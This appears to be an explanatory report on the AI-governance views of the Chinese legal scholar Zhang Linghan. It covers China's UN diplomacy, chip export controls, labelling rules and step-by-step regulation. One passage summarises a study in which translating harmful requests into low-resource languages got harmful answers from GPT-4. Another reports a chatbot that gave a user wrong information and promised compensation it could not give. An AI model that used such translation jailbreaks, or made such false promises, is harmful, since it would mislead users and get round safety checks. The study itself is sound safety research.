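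### Criticism of China's language at the UN

*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, examines what Chinese diplomats say about these subjects. The researchers collected 794 speeches that the diplomats gave in Chinese at the UN in 2024 and 2025, labelled passages by theme, and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as each other theme.

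AI came up in only 322 of the 8,451 labelled passages. Of the 412 overlaps between AI and another theme, 40% were with development, 29.4% with governance, 13.1% with security and only 1.7% with hegemony and the West. Chinese diplomats thus present AI most often as a matter of development and seldom as part of China's rivalry with the United States.

The researchers mainly conclude that China deliberately uses "normative ambiguity", meaning principles so broad that very different governments can accept them. They say this protects China from outside scrutiny and leaves it free to set its own rules at home. They add that China avoids discussing data governance, surveillance and enforcement, and that its help with infrastructure and skills also improves its image in future markets for Chinese technology.

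The counts are good evidence of what the diplomats emphasise but weaker evidence of intent, because diplomats from most countries prefer broad language and the researchers did not compare China with any other state. The claim about data governance also goes too far if applied to Chinese policy as a whole. In the Initiative, China calls for laws on privacy and data security and opposes the illegal collection of personal information. The criticism is stronger on surveillance and enforcement, because the Initiative contains no limits on government surveillance and no means of enforcing its principles.

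Chinese officials answer such criticism by pointing to practical work. "We are both advocates and implementers," Wang Yi said in September 2024, citing the Shanghai workshop. Fu Cong said in 2026 that the Global South must be able to take part effectively and that AI must not become "the preserve of rich countries or wealthy elites", according to *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*, a page from China's intellectual property office (CNIPA). In Yang Ran's China Daily article *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (2026), the experts quoted say that China's initiatives give developing countries a greater voice.

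Training courses and open models rebut the charge that China offers only words, but not the points about surveillance and enforcement. China's best defence on those is its argument that states with different political systems will agree on common principles only if each keeps control of its own policies. The drawback of requiring consensus, which applies equally to Zhang's preference for it, is that any government can keep a subject off the agenda by refusing to agree on it.

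## What does she say about conflicting national rules and technology barriers?

In the November 2023 interview with the Global Times, Zhang argued that China, the United States and Europe had different AI industries and different ways of governing them, so their best choice was to cooperate where they already agreed. The newspaper paraphrased her and did not explain how the industries differed. She explained part of China's position at the Shanghai forum in July 2024, where, according to Concordia AI, she said that a "leading follower" needs regulation that helps AI develop while making legal responsibility reasonably clear.

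An agreement among these three powers would cover most of the leading developers, but other countries would have to accept terms they had not helped to write. She argues for working through the UN in order to avoid this.

### Where US and Chinese rules overlapped

Zhang took her examples from an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed ten days before the interview appeared. She said the American and Chinese measures had much in common, including watermarks (visible or hidden marks that identify content as made by AI) and a requirement that companies carry out assessments in advance.

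The rules did overlap, but less closely than she suggested, because the two governments were using similar procedures to look for different things. Biden told the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarking, while Chinese regulators already required providers to label synthetic content. Biden also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, mainly to address dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Zhang wrote in 2026 that China's 2023 measures on generative AI concentrate on services, and particularly on the security of information content.

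President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. China, by contrast, issued detailed labelling measures and supporting national standards that year. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-made content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities have shifted their attention from writing rules to active supervision.

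Zhang's second example, assessment before release, came from an order that is no longer in force, but the practice has returned in the United States in another form. In June 2026 Trump called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In October an analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

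The two governments have also started to cooperate through a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which the United States announced after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. An incident channel requires less agreement about domestic rules than a common label or a shared test would.

### Do a model's risks depend on the user's language?

Zhang also told the Global Times that other countries could learn from China's work on Chinese-language models, which had shown that a model's risks vary with the language of its users. She said developers of Chinese chatbots need to watch for confusing, ambiguous and sarcastic content and filter out slang that may be discriminatory or insulting. In her view, the risks of Chinese AI content might be completely different from those of foreign AI.

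That is too strong, since invented facts and help with writing malware are harmful in any language. Her narrower point has experimental support. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little written material online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compared with under 1% for the English originals.

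A single global safety standard based on tests in English would therefore miss a lot. But states could agree on a common method, including which dangers to test for, how hard testers should try and what developers should publish. Local experts could then write the questions. Some speakers at the 2024 Shanghai forum wanted this kind of agreement. Concordia AI reports that Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called for a "shared vocabulary" in testing, and that Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, recommended testing standards that work across borders. However, countries whose languages have few speakers often have the fewest people able to run the tests.

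Deciding what counts as a risk is a bigger problem. Sarcasm may be an insult, a joke or criticism of the government. Zhang spoke of discrimination and insults, but Chinese rules also forbid AI services from producing content that the authorities consider subversive. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Communist Party's information control is embedded in Chinese models and can spread as other countries adopt them. A government could use the language argument to present censorship as a safety measure. Limiting the common standard to dangers that all participating states recognise would make this less likely and fit Zhang's own rule of cooperating within consensus.

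### Her forecast about chip controls

In October 2023 the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Zhang said this might briefly slow Chinese AI, because the US dominated the design, manufacture and sale of the advanced graphics chips used to train large models. (She overstated the American position on manufacture, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips.) She predicted that the restrictions would ultimately only lead China to speed up its own research and development. She gave no dates for either effect.

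The first part now looks optimistic, because China's shortage of computing power has lasted longer than what people would ordinarily call a short time. In July 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) still took the shortage as its starting point and assessed how Chinese companies were working around it. WAIC is the World AI Conference, held every year in Shanghai.

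Chinese developers have made rapid progress all the same. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, sets out the case with three models:

- Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came fourth of 189 models in an overall ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.
- DeepSeek's V4 Pro came close to the best closed models on programming tests.
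- Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 beat American rivals on one cybersecurity test.

All three companies let anyone download their models, and Zhou says they charge a fraction of American prices. He concludes that the gap between the two countries keeps narrowing. He advocates China's approach and chose results that favor it, and American companies have since released stronger models. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American laboratories have better models they have not released. A gap of some months is still small for a country that has spent years under export controls.

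It is less clear that the progress came from China's own research, as Zhang predicted. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Two of Zhou's three examples come from the accused companies. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. If the American official is right, Chinese companies have caught up partly by distilling American models, and Zhang's forecast is only partly correct.

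There is less evidence about the chips themselves. A China Daily photograph from the July 2026 conference shows an array of 512 DF1000 chips developed by Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai startup. The display confirms that Chinese companies are designing alternatives, but not that they can make enough of them or match the best American designs.

China has begun to build its own barriers. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one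 aim was to prevent misuse.

The proposal supports Zhang's forecast in one respect, because a government has little reason to restrict exports of technology that nobody abroad wants. It also weakens China's complaint about technology barriers. A developing country that wants to run a restricted model on its own servers could be in much the same position as one shut out by the exclusive groupings the Initiative opposes, even though a national export list is not such a grouping.

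Nobody can say how fast Chinese AI would have developed without the American controls. China was already funding a domestic chip industry before the controls began, and the United States has both tightened and loosened them since 2023. Zhang was right about the direction of Chinese research, but the evidence doesn't support her suggestion that the controls would do little lasting harm. It also doesn't show how much of the recovery they caused.

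### Regulation in small steps

By April 2026 Zhang was writing about a different question, how a country should make its rules. In her China Daily article, she described Chinese regulation as driven by problems, focused on applications and built up in steps. Her most recent example was the 2026 interim measures on AI services that imitate human companions.

Companies were designing chatbots to engage people emotionally, and Zhang listed dependency, social isolation and manipulation among the dangers, especially for children and older people. Regulators then wrote rules for this type of service instead of for AI in general. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and give vulnerable groups extra protection. The disclosure duty builds on rules from 2022 that already required providers to label synthetic images, audio and video.

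The regulators' December 2025 draft of the measures also included a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under official supervision and regulators can learn from the tests. According to the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), no Chinese ministry-level rule had expressly provided for one before.

The approach suits companion chatbots, where harm builds up gradually and officials can observe it, but is a poor fit for dangers that might be severe the first time they occur. Zhang saw it as a strength that China's rules respond to observable risks and not to "hypothetical future scenarios". At the Shanghai forum two years earlier, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, had warned that governance must anticipate future advances as well as deal with today's technology. Zhang's talk there, as Concordia AI summarised it, gave more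 space to long-term needs than her 2026 article does.

Narrow rules also leave gaps between them. In *Surge in AI-related court cases*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post that a growing number of disputes had increased calls for a comprehensive law, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, was working on one. Zhang Linghan discussed one such dispute in *法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about university applications and then promised compensation. A Hangzhou court held that the promise had no legal force and rejected the user's claim. Zhang Linghan said courts often dismiss claims over non-material harm because victims cannot show a substantial loss, and called for legislation to recognise such harm.

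### Her comparison with the EU

In her known statements, Zhang does not directly compare the Chinese approach she describes with the EU's AI Act, a single law that sorts AI systems into levels of risk and sets duties for each. CGTN mentions the Act in its introduction to her August 2024 interview but attributes no comparison to her.

She came closest to a comparison in her talk at the Shanghai forum a month earlier, where she pointed out limitations of a "risk-based" approach and said China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy instead. Concordia AI does not record her naming the EU, though listeners would probably have thought of it. The contrast is also unclear, because the Chinese strategy, as summarised, itself begins by sorting risks into immediate ones and uncertain future ones.

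In her 2026 article, Zhang distinguished China's approach more clearly, presenting it as an alternative to "single-framework legislative models". That description fits the EU's law, though again she didn't name it. The two approaches differ mainly in timing, as European legislators set out most of the categories in advance, while Chinese regulators add a rule when a problem appears. Their content is more similar. Like China's rules, the AI Act assigns many duties according to how people use a system and requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. That disclosure duty would be a better candidate for cooperation among the three powers, at least between China and Europe, than anything Zhang mentioned in 2023.

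### Does she still want unified rules?

In 2023 Zhang complained about "the absence of unified governance rules" for AI across borders. She may have changed her mind by April 2026, when she wrote that effective governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they emerge, experimenting and refining the rules over time.

The 2026 article gives that reading some support. Zhang opened with the state of global AI governance and ended by offering China's experience as a reference for other countries. If many governments took the advice, each would write quick rules for its own problems, and fragmentation would probably get worse. By 2026 she had also seen states create a UN panel and a UN dialogue without the power to make rules, which may have lowered her expectations.

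The other reading is that she was discussing two separate tasks. Her 2023 complaint was about coordination between states, while nearly all of the 2026 article is about how one state legislates. Right after the remark about grand designs, she wrote that China is moving towards "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework", so she is very unlikely to have meant that common principles are unnecessary.

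She takes a similar position in her other work. In a 2024 law journal article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, she argued that China's AI law should consist of general provisions that legislators would improve step by step. She also wanted the law to suit both international cooperation and competition, and to borrow sensibly from foreign laws and international rules. In the July 2026 interview with The Paper, she said that AI legislation is a system and that no single law could solve every problem at once. A high-level law would set the principles, and narrower laws would follow as the technology changed, which she said would keep the system consistent and responsive.

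The second reading, that the "grand design" she doubts is a single domestic statute that tries to settle everything in advance, has much better support. She could doubt such a statute and still want common rules between states. Others at the 2024 Shanghai forum made similar distinctions. Robert Trager of Oxford University proposed international safety standards but said that some areas of AI governance do not need to be handled internationally. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, preferred "safety in parallel" to "safety by agreement". Under his approach, Chinese and American experts would compare good practice first, and their leaders might reach an agreement later.

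Zhou Yajin, one of the experts the People's Daily interviewed in March 2026, warned that companies' compliance costs will rise steeply if regional laws differ too much. The more rules China quickly adds at home, the more it may later have to reconcile with those of other countries. Zhang's advice to cooperate where there is consensus helps when rules already overlap, but she has no known proposal for cases where they conflict.

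She had an obvious opportunity to offer one on 17 July 2026, when her university and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, held a forum on global AI policy in Shanghai. Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026) describes what appears to be the same event, where UN officials and other leaders called for multilateral governance of AI and warned that its rapid expansion could worsen inequality between countries. China Daily published extracts from four of the forum's speeches in *Moving from AI race to AI governance* (Lessig, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), but none is by Zhang. As director of the university's AI law institute, she may well have attended or helped to organise the forum, but there is no evidence that she spoke.

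Twelve days later, The Paper asked her, as a UN expert, about China's path in global AI governance. She first described China's domestic model, which she said balances development and safety, leaving room for innovation while using tools such as algorithm registration.
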